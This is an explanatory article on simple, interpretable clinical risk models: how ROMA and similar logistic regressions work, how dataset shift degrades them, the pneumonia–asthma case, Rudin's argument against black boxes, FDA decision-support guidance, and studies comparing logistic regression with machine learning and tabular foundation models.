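# Simple interpretable models in biomedicine and how their errors change with the patient population

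## Risk models, patient populations and how the two can stop matching

A clinical prediction model is a rule that turns facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms or a laboratory value, into an estimated risk. The risk may be of a condition the patient already has, such as cancer in an ovarian mass, or of a future event, such as death within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors use the estimate to decide whom to refer, treat or reassure. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports that there are more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the prognosis of covid-19, but that very few are in routine use.

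A hospital choosing a risk model often wants one that its staff can read, so that a doctor can see which measurement raised a patient's risk and by how much. Usually someone else fitted the model years earlier, using data from other patients. The true relation between the measurements and the outcome is also rarely the straight line that a readable model assumes. The patients whose data were used to fit the model are the source population, and the patients the hospital will use it on are the target population. When the two populations differ, even a good model can become less accurate, and a model with the wrong form tends to lose more accuracy.

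### One patient's risk, worked out by hand

Logistic regression is a standard model of the readable sort. It multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With two predictors:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

risk = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

The sum z is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk.

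A real example is ROMA, the Risk of Ovarian Malignancy Algorithm, which Moore proposed in 2009. It uses the blood levels of two proteins, HE4 and CA125. *Biomarkers and algorithms for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, a review, gives its coefficients. For postmenopausal women, z = −8.09 + 1.04 × ln(HE4) + 0.732 × ln(CA125), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the risk is eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ). If a postmenopausal woman has an HE4 of 70 and a CA125 of 40, then z = −8.09 + 1.04 × 4.248 + 0.732 × 3.689 = −0.971. Her risk is therefore 0.379 / 1.379, or 27.5%.

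The coefficients are also easy to interpret. A coefficient in a linear model is the expected change in the response per unit of the predictor, with the others held fixed (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022, *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*). Here the predictors are logarithms, so doublings are easier to think about than units. Doubling HE4 roughly doubles this woman's odds of cancer, and doubling CA125 multiplies them by about 1.7. The equation for women before menopause is different (intercept −12.0, with coefficients of 2.38 for HE4 and 0.0626 for CA125), and doubling CA125 raises the odds by only 4%. With that equation, the same two blood values would give a risk of 16%. A single coefficient for CA125 could not describe both groups of women, which is presumably why ROMA has two equations.

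Although the model is readable, interpreting its result requires knowing how the laboratory measured the proteins. For postmenopausal women, the cut-off between low and high risk is 29.9% with Roche's method and 25.3% with Abbott's, so a result of 27.5% means low risk with Roche's and high risk with Abbott's. *Circulating Adipokines, Tissue Receptor Expression, and Body Composition*, a 2026 study of ovarian carcinoma, uses the same coefficients with kits from a third manufacturer.

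### Where the coefficients come from

Fitting a model means searching for the coefficients that make its predictions as close as possible to what happened to the source patients. "Close" needs a definition, and the definition is a loss function L, which gives a penalty for predicting f(x) when the outcome was y. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, write the quantity to minimise as the average loss over the n available patients:

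R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

The usual loss for logistic regression is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the woman above has cancer, the loss is −ln(0.275) = 1.29, and if her mass is benign, it is −ln(0.725) = 0.32. The computer adjusts the coefficients to minimize the average loss over all source patients.

Every source patient counts once in that average. A group that makes up 2% of the source data therefore has little influence on the coefficients, even if it will make up half of the target population. Counting some patients more heavily can help, as later sections explain. The hospital would like to minimise the average loss over its own future patients, but nobody can compute that in advance. The average over the source patients is a good substitute only if the two populations are alike.

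### Ranking patients well and getting their risks wrong

There are several ways to score a risk model, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 40 in 100 patients given a risk of 40% will have the outcome. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is coded 1 if it occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

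Consider four invented patients and two models, the second of which simply divides the first one's risks by ten.

| Patient | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

There are four ways to pair a patient who had the outcome with one who did not. Both models put three of the four pairs in the right order, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. But model A's risks add up to 2.0 events, which is the number that occurred, and model B's add up to only 0.2. Model A has a Brier score of 0.20 and model B has 0.44. Giving all four patients a risk of 50% would produce a score of 0.25, which is better than model B's.

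Predicting the overall frequency p for everyone gives a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do. A low score may mean only that the outcome is rare, so comparing Brier scores makes sense only when they come from the same patients.

A milder version of model B's problem happens in practice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its source population was 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. In 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, its AUROC was 0.91, which is very good, but its predicted risks added up to only about 350 malignant tumours. The women had 434, 23% more than predicted. Doctors often use a 10% risk as the threshold for more extensive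 surgery, so a model that underestimates risk will put some women below the threshold who should be above it, even if it ranks them well.

### Errors that more data reduces and errors it does not

Here, a simple model is one with few adjustable parts and a rule that a person can read in full. Examples include linear and logistic regressions, and points scores, in which the doctor adds up a few whole numbers. A flexible model can represent curves and interactions that nobody specified in advance. In an interaction, the effect of one predictor depends on another, as the effect of CA125 depends on menopause in ROMA. Neural networks are flexible models, and so are boosted trees, which are long sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

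Both sorts of model make random error because they are fitted to a finite sample, and a different sample from the same population would have given different coefficients. Collins and colleagues show how large this error can be with data on 20,207 injured patients, of whom 3,089 died. They repeatedly drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, fitted a logistic regression to each, and measured its AUROC on the same patients. Four of the 14 predictors were clinical measurements and the other ten were random noise. With all the data, the AUROC was 0.815. In small samples it ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was much too high on average, because the model had fitted random patterns in the sample. In very large samples this overestimate almost disappeared.

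Random error also makes the predicted risks less accurate. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) test a logistic regression that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model had ten coefficients and was fitted to 2,188 patients, of whom only 135 died. On 38,642 other patients from the same trial, the AUROC was 0.81 and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction, but predicted risks above 20% were too high. Models fitted to too few events typically make predictions that are too extreme, so the small sample is the most likely explanation. Differences between the patients may also have contributed, because those used to fit the model all came from the western United States and the others did not.

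Approximation error is the error that remains, even with unlimited data, when a model has the wrong form. Suppose that a third of the source patients have low blood potassium, a third normal and a third high, and that their true risks of death are 20%, 5% and 20%. (The numbers are invented, but both low and high potassium are dangerous.) In a logistic regression with potassium as the only predictor, the predicted risk can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat as potassium increases. The best fit here is flat, so the model gives everyone a risk of 15%, which is three times the true risk for patients with normal potassium. Fitting it on three million patients instead of three hundred would only make the 15% estimate more precise. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of coefficients makes it equal to the true relation.

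Not all of the usual measures detect this problem. The flat model's Brier score is 0.1275, against 0.1225 for a model that knew the true risks, and the difference looks small. The flat model is also calibrated, since 15% of the patients given a risk of 15% die. Only its AUROC of 0.5 reveals the problem, and in a model with several other predictors the AUROC might look fine too. Van Calster and colleagues use "strong calibration" to mean agreement between predicted and observed risk at every combination of predictor values, which they consider unachievable in practice.

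Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, set out the general accounting. Compare the fitted model with the best conceivable predictor, which also makes mistakes, since patients with identical measurements can have different outcomes. The fitted model's extra error is then

extra error = approximation error + estimation error

where estimation error is their name for what is here random error. (They add a third term for cases where the computer fails to find the best fit.) Allowing more complicated rules lowers the approximation error, possibly to zero, but with the same amount of data it tends to raise the random error, because there are more candidate rules to tell apart. A flexible model could learn the potassium curve and would need more patients to do it reliably.

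Bias and variance match these two errors in ordinary linear regression, but not in every model. In Brown and Ali's experiments with decision trees, bias fell to zero while approximation error remained.

### Three ways for the patients to change

A risk model's source population can be quite specific. For ROMA, Moore and colleagues enrolled women who already had a pelvic mass and were awaiting surgery, according to *Biomarkers in Ovarian Pathology*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the same intended users in its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* and warns against using the test for screening. Even among such women, the proportion with a malignant or borderline tumour varies. It was 30% (151 of 503) in Moore's study and 19% (86 of 461) in the validation study that the FDA reviewed.

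Dataset shift is any difference between the source and target joint distributions of the predictors, X, and the outcome, Y. The joint distribution can be factored as P(X) × P(Y given X) or as P(Y) × P(X given Y). In each of the standard kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of predictors P(X) changes, but a patient with given predictors has the same risk as before. This happens, for example, when a hospital has older patients than the source hospital but a 75-year-old with given measurements is equally likely to die in either place. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses real intensive care records to study such differences between hospitals. One of its target hospitals has older patients than the source hospital and another has younger ones, and ethnicity also differs. Given enough data,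 a model with the right form stays accurate under covariate shift, but a misspecified one may not.

Under label shift, the frequency of the outcome P(Y) changes, while patients with the disease look the same as before, and so do patients without it. In Moore's study, ROMA marked as high risk 108 of the 117 postmenopausal women with malignant or borderline tumours and 38 of the 150 with benign masses, so 74% of the women marked high risk had a malignant or borderline tumour. In a general clinic where only one woman in ten had such a tumour, the figure would be 29% if the test performed identically within each group. A score fitted in that clinic would give risks that are much too low in a referral centre with Moore's higher prevalence. Label shift therefore changes a given patient's risk, but it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

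Concept shift is a change in P(Y given X), the risk of a patient with given predictors. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, give the example of a new treatment that alters the course of a disease. If the treatment halves mortality, a patient for whom the old model predicts a 20% risk now has a risk of 10%, but the patient's measurements don't show the change. The model still predicts 20%, with no warning, which Fernández-Narro and colleagues call a silent failure. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) also points to different standards of care between centres, and to unrecorded prognostic factors, such as genetic alterations in a tumour, that are more common in one place than in another.

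Shifts in hospitals seldom fit these definitions neatly. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) holds that mixed shifts are more common than not, and that a remedy designed for only one kind cannot deal with them. Wan and colleagues drop the requirement that the other factor stay fixed, and their own work on sleep supports this choice. Picking people from the general population who matched sleep-clinic patients on every measured characteristic did not give equivalent predictions, because some of the factors that lead people to a sleep clinic are not in the data.

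The looser definition can hide why a model's errors changed. Wan and colleagues give as an example of label shift a model for deep vein thrombosis that doctors developed in secondary care, where more of the patients have the condition, and then tried in primary care. Its sensitivity and specificity both fell. But sensitivity is calculated only among patients with a thrombosis and specificity only among those without one, so a change in prevalence alone would not have affected either. Unless chance or a change in measurement caused the drop, the primary care patients differed from the secondary care patients in more than how many had a thrombosis.

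## Why clinicians and regulators favour models they can read

A hospital that suspects a risk model no longer suits its patients can start by reading the formula, if it is short enough. A statistician, senior doctor or regulator's reviewer auditing the model can find some faults this way without any patient data. Reading won't reveal every fault, and some evidence suggests that showing the formula to the people who use the predictions makes them less alert to mistakes.

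### What an auditor can check with a calculator

All four coefficients of ROMA, the ovarian cancer test described above, are positive, as a doctor would expect, because ovarian cancer tends to raise both HE4 and CA125. It is more surprising that CA125 counts for so much less before menopause than after it. For a woman with an HE4 of 70, raising CA125 from 40 to 5,000 increases her ROMA risk from 27.5% to 93% after menopause, but only from 16% to 20.5% before it. The difference may be justified, because benign conditions such as endometriosis often raise CA125 in younger women. But a doctor who expects a very high CA125 to change the result substantially should know that it has little effect before menopause.

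The auditor can also recompute any patient's risk. If the hospital's software reports 35% for the woman whose risk should be 27.5%, somebody has probably used the wrong units or equation. In a short formula, the auditor can easily spot an unsuitable predictor, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis. If one term is wrong, the auditor can change it without changing the others.

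These checks are harder with an ensemble of a thousand boosted trees. A computer can recompute a patient's risk, and the auditor can test extreme patients one at a time. But 20 yes-or-no predictors have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and the ensemble's prediction for any of them may be an exception to the general pattern. In a linear score, 20 coefficients and a constant determine the risk for every combination. Removing a predictor usually means refitting the ensemble, which can change every patient's prediction.

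### The pneumonia model that made asthma look protective

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and reanalysed one of its datasets with a newer method.

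The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks. Another method learned if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

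Some invented numbers show how the error gets into a model. Suppose that 11% of patients without asthma die, that 6% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and that 20% of them would die at home. A logistic regression fitted to the hospital's records, with asthma as its only predictor, gives asthma a coefficient of

ln(0.06/0.94) − ln(0.11/0.89) = −0.66

so asthma appears to roughly halve the odds of death. If the hospital then sends these patients home because of their low predicted risk, their true risk becomes 20% and the model still predicts 6%. This is a concept shift, and the hospital causes it by using the model.

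The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks, even though it was less accurate. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could set that coefficient to zero or make it positive. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by retraining them without the asthma variable, but they worried about patterns they didn't know about. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was protective.

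Caruana and colleagues are certain that the networks had learned the asthma pattern, but they infer this from the rule and report no test of it. Later accounts sometimes present the pattern as an error that a black-box model had learned, as Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) do in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, although people saw the error in models they could read.

The 2015 analysis used 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and 46 predictors. The new model was a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

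log odds = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve fitted to the data, where logistic regression would use a straight line. The fitting procedure learns the curves first, then searches for pairs of predictors that explain some of the remaining error. Here it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. That is too many for a simple model in the sense used here, but a doctor can look at each term as a graph.

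The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate graph was odd because the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently recorded all normal values as zero, which was the entry for 91% of the patients.

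Nobody had noticed the chest pain problem in the 1990s. A later conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports the same problem with heart disease and explains that the rule-based system had learned no rules about either condition. But the project also had a logistic regression, and if that included chest pain, anyone could have read its coefficient. A readable model helps only if someone reads all of it.

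It is easy to change the asthma term but hard to choose the right value for it. Deleting the term gives patients with asthma the same predicted risk as otherwise identical patients without asthma, which is still too low for those who go home. The records contain too few such patients to estimate how much too low, so a doctor has to supply a value. Refitting the model without asthma might not help either, because a related predictor such as wheezing could take over part of its effect.

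### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The alternative to a readable model is a flexible one whose predictions are explained afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is a bad substitute when the decision matters. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for a person to follow.

SHAP, a popular method of explanation, takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the predictors. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of a patient with a risk of 15% where the average is 10%. SHAP might attribute +2 percentage points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to medication. These values don't support the same conclusions as the points in a linear score, although they look similar.

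Suppose that a black box predicts a 10% risk for everyone except patients with both low blood pressure and fast breathing, for whom it predicts 50%. Half of all patients have each sign, independently of the other, so the average prediction is 20%. For a patient with both signs, SHAP divides the 30 points above the average between them by adding the signs in each possible order and averaging the results. Low blood pressure adds 10 points if it comes first (from 20% to 30%) and 20 if it comes second (from 30% to 50%), so it gets 15 points, and so does fast breathing. These values add up to exactly 30 points, but they don't show that the prediction rises only when both signs are present. If the patient's blood pressure were normal, the prediction would be 10%, though a doctor might conclude from the SHAP values that it would be 35%.

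A linear score without an interaction term would be easy to read but misspecified, so its predictions would be wrong for some patients.

Rudin argues that an explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of cases is wrong for the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which these are. It may also rely on different variables from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. The company's documentation suggests that the COMPAS formula is simple enough to read, but auditors can't check it because the company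 keeps it secret.

Two of Rudin's other arguments apply to hospitals. First, doctors often have information that a model leaves out, and they can adjust for it sensibly only if they can see what the model already includes. A doctor using ROMA, for example, can see that it doesn't use ultrasound results. Second, the more inputs a model needs, the more chances people have to enter one wrongly. COMPAS needs more than 130 items, and if each has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 5% for a five-item form.

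Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate (see the next section). In theory, Rudin argues, a finite dataset usually allows many different models with almost the same accuracy, which Rudin calls a Rashomon set, and a large enough set probably includes a simple model. Rudin offers this as a plausible explanation, not a proof. The argument concerns accuracy on one dataset, so two models that do equally well on the source population may still differ a lot on the target population.

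Finding the simple model can be hard work. Doctors have often built points scores by hand, or by rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression, which according to Rudin tends to lose accuracy. Rudin's group instead has a computer search for the whole-number coefficients, from −10 to 10, that minimise

average logistic loss + λ × (number of predictors used)

The constant λ is the penalty for each predictor, so the model includes a predictor only if it reduces the average loss by more than λ. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a score by hand before using this method.

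Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require developers to report how well readable models perform on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, because a regulator wouldn't have to decide whether two models were equally accurate.

### What American and European rules require

In the United States, a software developer can sometimes avoid medical device regulation by letting doctors see the basis of a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes two resulting categories, software that the FDA regulates as a device and software that is exempt.

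Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with medical information about a patient or with other medical information, such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions or make recommendations to that professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

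The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It is not legally binding, and it names no class of model that passes or fails the fourth criterion. It lists both statistical modelling and machine learning as examples of methods a developer might describe. It recommends a plain-language account of the method "regardless of the complexity of the software", but allows other approaches that also make independent review possible.

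Much of the information the FDA wants is about patients. Developers should name the intended population, list the inputs, report the validation results, and describe the source data well enough for doctors to judge whether the data represent their patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values for the individual patient.

One of the guidance's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but it fails the fourth criterion because doctors can't tell which inputs it uses, how the cases were distributed across sites and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The type of algorithm is not one of the reasons. A linear score would make the most influential variables easy to identify, which gives developers a practical reason to prefer one, but they would still have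 to describe the data.

The FDA treats even a simple score as a medical device if it informs urgent decisions, as a points score that sounds an alarm for sepsis does, because it holds that doctors are unlikely to have time to review the score. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software remains under full oversight if it predicts events in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) criticises the agency for still not explaining where "time critical" begins, and lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address.

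According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose the use, purpose and limitations of their systems. This duty doesn't by itself favour simple models, because the provider of a neural network can disclose those facts as easily as the provider of a points score. Rudin makes a similar complaint about the GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, which at most entitles people to an explanation and leaves unclear whether that explanation has to be accurate.

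### When the coefficients themselves mislead

Checking the signs of coefficients is less reliable when predictors are correlated. For example, one score might add 0.04 times a patient's first blood pressure reading, while another adds 0.06 times the first reading and subtracts 0.02 times the second. If both readings are 150, each score adds 6.0, and if the second reading is 140, they add 6.0 and 6.2. The predictions are nearly the same, but an auditor would object to the second score because it seems to treat high blood pressure as protective. Caruana and colleagues give a related warning that some of their own graphs would change if someone added or removed a correlated predictor and refitted the model.

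An auditor can partly solve this problem by changing the overlapping predictors together and looking at the total effect. Another option is to rule out implausible signs from the start. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues did this in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026), when they refitted a score that nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals use to judge a patient's risk of falling. They allowed no negative coefficients and never gave an older age group fewer points than a younger one. In the new score, patients aged 60 to 69 get 0.6 points instead of 1, and those aged 70 to 79 get 1.0 instead of 2.

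The same constraint on the pneumonia data would probably have set the asthma coefficient to zero. That would have made the model safer, but it would also have hidden the negative coefficient that revealed the effect of intensive care. It seems better to fit the model without constraints first, check the signs, and then add the constraints.

### Whether validation can replace reading

A more basic objection is that patients care about results. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if nobody can follow its reasoning. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend rigorous validation on the developer's own data and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability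 for clinical use. Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), are also sceptical of explanations produced after the fact. They say these give users "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

Most of this criticism is aimed at explanations of black boxes, and Rudin would agree with it. The disagreement is about whether a model that validates well also needs to be readable, and the pneumonia case suggests that it does. Caruana and colleagues tested their model on 4,352 patients from the same dataset, in which people with asthma presumably received the same intensive care. Deleting the asthma term would therefore tend to make the test results slightly worse, although it makes the model safer for deciding whom to admit. Validation at another hospital would not reveal the error either if that hospital also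 sent these patients to intensive care. A trial in which the model actually decided on admissions could reveal it, but only by putting patients at risk.

However, a reader notices only errors that look strange. If a coefficient has the expected sign but is twice as large as it should be, the formula will look fine, and only comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes will reveal the error.

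### People who saw the formula caught fewer mistakes

Rudin's argument depends on people making good use of a formula once they have it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two predictors or eight.

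The formula helped people work out what the model would predict, at least when the model had only two predictors. The important test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't, so their own estimates were worse.

In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw an on-screen warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers think the difference arises because a display full of numbers distracts people from what is odd about the case.

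The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and the result depends on very few unusual cases, so it may not apply to doctors. It is also weak evidence about auditors. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the coefficients and could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they remark that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. A formula can help someone who has time to study it, even if it distracts a clinician during a short appointment.

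A warning about unusual patients may be more useful to a doctor than a table of coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the formula until the user asks for it, though they didn't test this. In its guidance, the FDA also tells developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first.

### Readable, trusted and correct

Being readable, being trusted and being correct are separate properties of a model, though people often assume that the first brings the other two. In the first apartment experiment, participants rated their confidence in the readable two-predictor model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than their confidence in the eight-predictor black box. They followed its predictions no more closely, and in the second experiment the difference in confidence was not significant. On ordinary apartments, they would have done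 better, on average, by copying either model exactly. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn of the opposite danger, that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

Whether a model is correct also depends on how it is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the pneumonia model is a good one for a health insurer, even though asthma lowers its predicted risk. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, and those with asthma do die less often. The asthma coefficient is wrong for a doctor deciding whether to provide that care.

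The Johns Hopkins score has a similar problem. Only about 500 of some 54,000 hospital stays included a fall, and nurses had already taken precautions with the patients they were most worried about. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues therefore defined high risk mainly by those precautions, such as bed alarms and constant observation. Falls occurred in about 1.6% of the stays they classed as high risk and 0.5% of those they classed as low risk, so the definition is related to falling. But they fitted the new score, which anyone can read, mostly to predict how much protection the nurses had thought a patient needed.

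## How much accuracy a simple model gives up, and how to check its fit

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, and the evidence from ordinary medical tables mostly supports this. Logistic regression often performs about as well as a flexible model, though its AUROC is sometimes a few hundredths lower. The loss depends on how curved the true relationship is and whether there are enough patients for a flexible model to learn the curves. Some of the loss is avoidable, because an interpretable model can include curves. But most researchers who publish a logistic regression don't report checking whether straight lines fit their data.

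### Comparisons from 2019 to 2026

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known comparison, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and 8 events per predictor, where an event is a patient who has the outcome. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUROC between the two methods was zero. If logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.75, the 95% interval for machine learning would run from about 0.71 to 0.78.

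In another 137 comparisons, which were at high risk of bias, machine learning appeared to do better, by enough to raise an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81. Much of that advantage may not be real, because the bias lies in how researchers made the comparisons. The four most common machine learning methods were single decision trees, random forests (which average many trees), neural networks and support vector machines. Boosted trees were less common. The review compared models only on AUROC, because 56 of the 71 studies did not address calibration.

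A later review, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, covers the narrower question of which stroke patients will fail to recover even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had a mean AUROC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The reviewers think small samples and overfitting explain the low values. The same causes could explain an AUROC as high as 0.98.

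*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, July 2026) compared twelve established methods, including logistic regression, on twelve clinical tasks such as predicting survival after colorectal cancer. Boosted trees had the highest AUROC on 11 tasks and a random forest on the twelfth. The datasets had 788 to 139,528 patients and 15 to 1,877 predictors. The researchers fitted each method to 70% of the patients, resampling them 100 times, and measured AUROC on the other 30%.

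Logistic regression never came first, but that alone is weak evidence against it. If twelve equally good methods finished in random order, any one of them would miss first place on all twelve tasks about 35% of the time. The success of the tree ensembles is harder to attribute to luck. They made up seven of the twelve methods, and in a random order they would win every task only about 0.2% of the time. (The true chance is somewhat higher, because five of the tasks use the same cancer registry.)

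The first-place ranking doesn't show how large the lead was, and the way the researchers handled missing data probably made it larger. They replaced missing numbers with −9. A tree can split off the patients with −9 into a separate group, but a logistic regression treats −9 as a measurement. A patient with no albumin result then counts as having an impossibly low albumin, and one coefficient has to fit both the real values and the missing ones. A careful analyst would have added an indicator for missing values, which might have closed part of the gap.

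Shaktah and colleagues also tested TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. This is a large neural network that its developers train in advance on millions of artificial tables. It takes a hospital's dataset as input and predicts new patients' risks without further fitting. TabPFN beat the best established method on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02.

### Ebrahim's simulation

Researchers can't observe real patients' true risks, so they judge calibration from outcomes, which are noisy. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, avoided this problem by simulating patients with known true risks. Ebrahim registered the analysis plan in October 2026, before the main run, and compared three foundation models with five established methods. The reference method was a penalised logistic regression, which keeps coefficients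 from becoming extreme when events are few and makes the average predicted risk equal the observed frequency.

The main part of the study used eight predictors and four forms of the true relation between predictors and risk. In one, the log odds were a weighted sum of the predictors, so logistic regression had the right form. The other three added curves, added interactions, or changed the formula that converts the sum into a risk. In the interaction form, for example, a yes-or-no predictor made the effect of another predictor 50% stronger. Ebrahim tested each form with event rates of 3%, 10% and 30% and samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients, and each combination was one of 48 scenarios. Ten more scenarios tested complications such as adding 22 useless predictors.

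The main measure was the average gap between a predicted risk and the true risk among patients given that prediction. Ebrahim counted a difference between two models only if it clearly exceeded one percentage point, or 0.3 points when the event rate was 3%. TabPFN-3.5 matched the logistic regression in 44 scenarios and beat it in 4. Mitra-v2 matched it in 44 and beat it in 2, with 2 unclear. TabICLv2 matched it in 40, beat it in 4 and did worse in 4. All the wins over logistic regression came with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events.

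The margins are wide, and Ebrahim points out that in 12 of the 48 scenarios even the true risks counted only as equivalent to the logistic regression's predictions. A model of the wrong form can also score well on this measure. The flat potassium model described above would have an error of zero because it is calibrated overall. The result therefore shows that the predicted risks were about right on average at each level of predicted risk, but not that logistic regression captured the interactions.

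Ebrahim also drew 1,000 designs at random, with 4 to 30 predictors, 150 to 4,000 patients and event rates of 2% to 40%. The foundation models did better by more than one percentage point in 25% to 38% of designs, depending on the model, and worse by that much in none. Most of these gains were in small samples with many predictors. The finding that the foundation models were never worse by that much is uncertain, because Ebrahim ran each design only once and classified the designs using a statistical model that smoothed the results. That model matched the main results in only 12 to 15 of the 48 scenarios, and it predicted small losses for the foundation models at 3,000 patients.

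### Why the comparisons disagree

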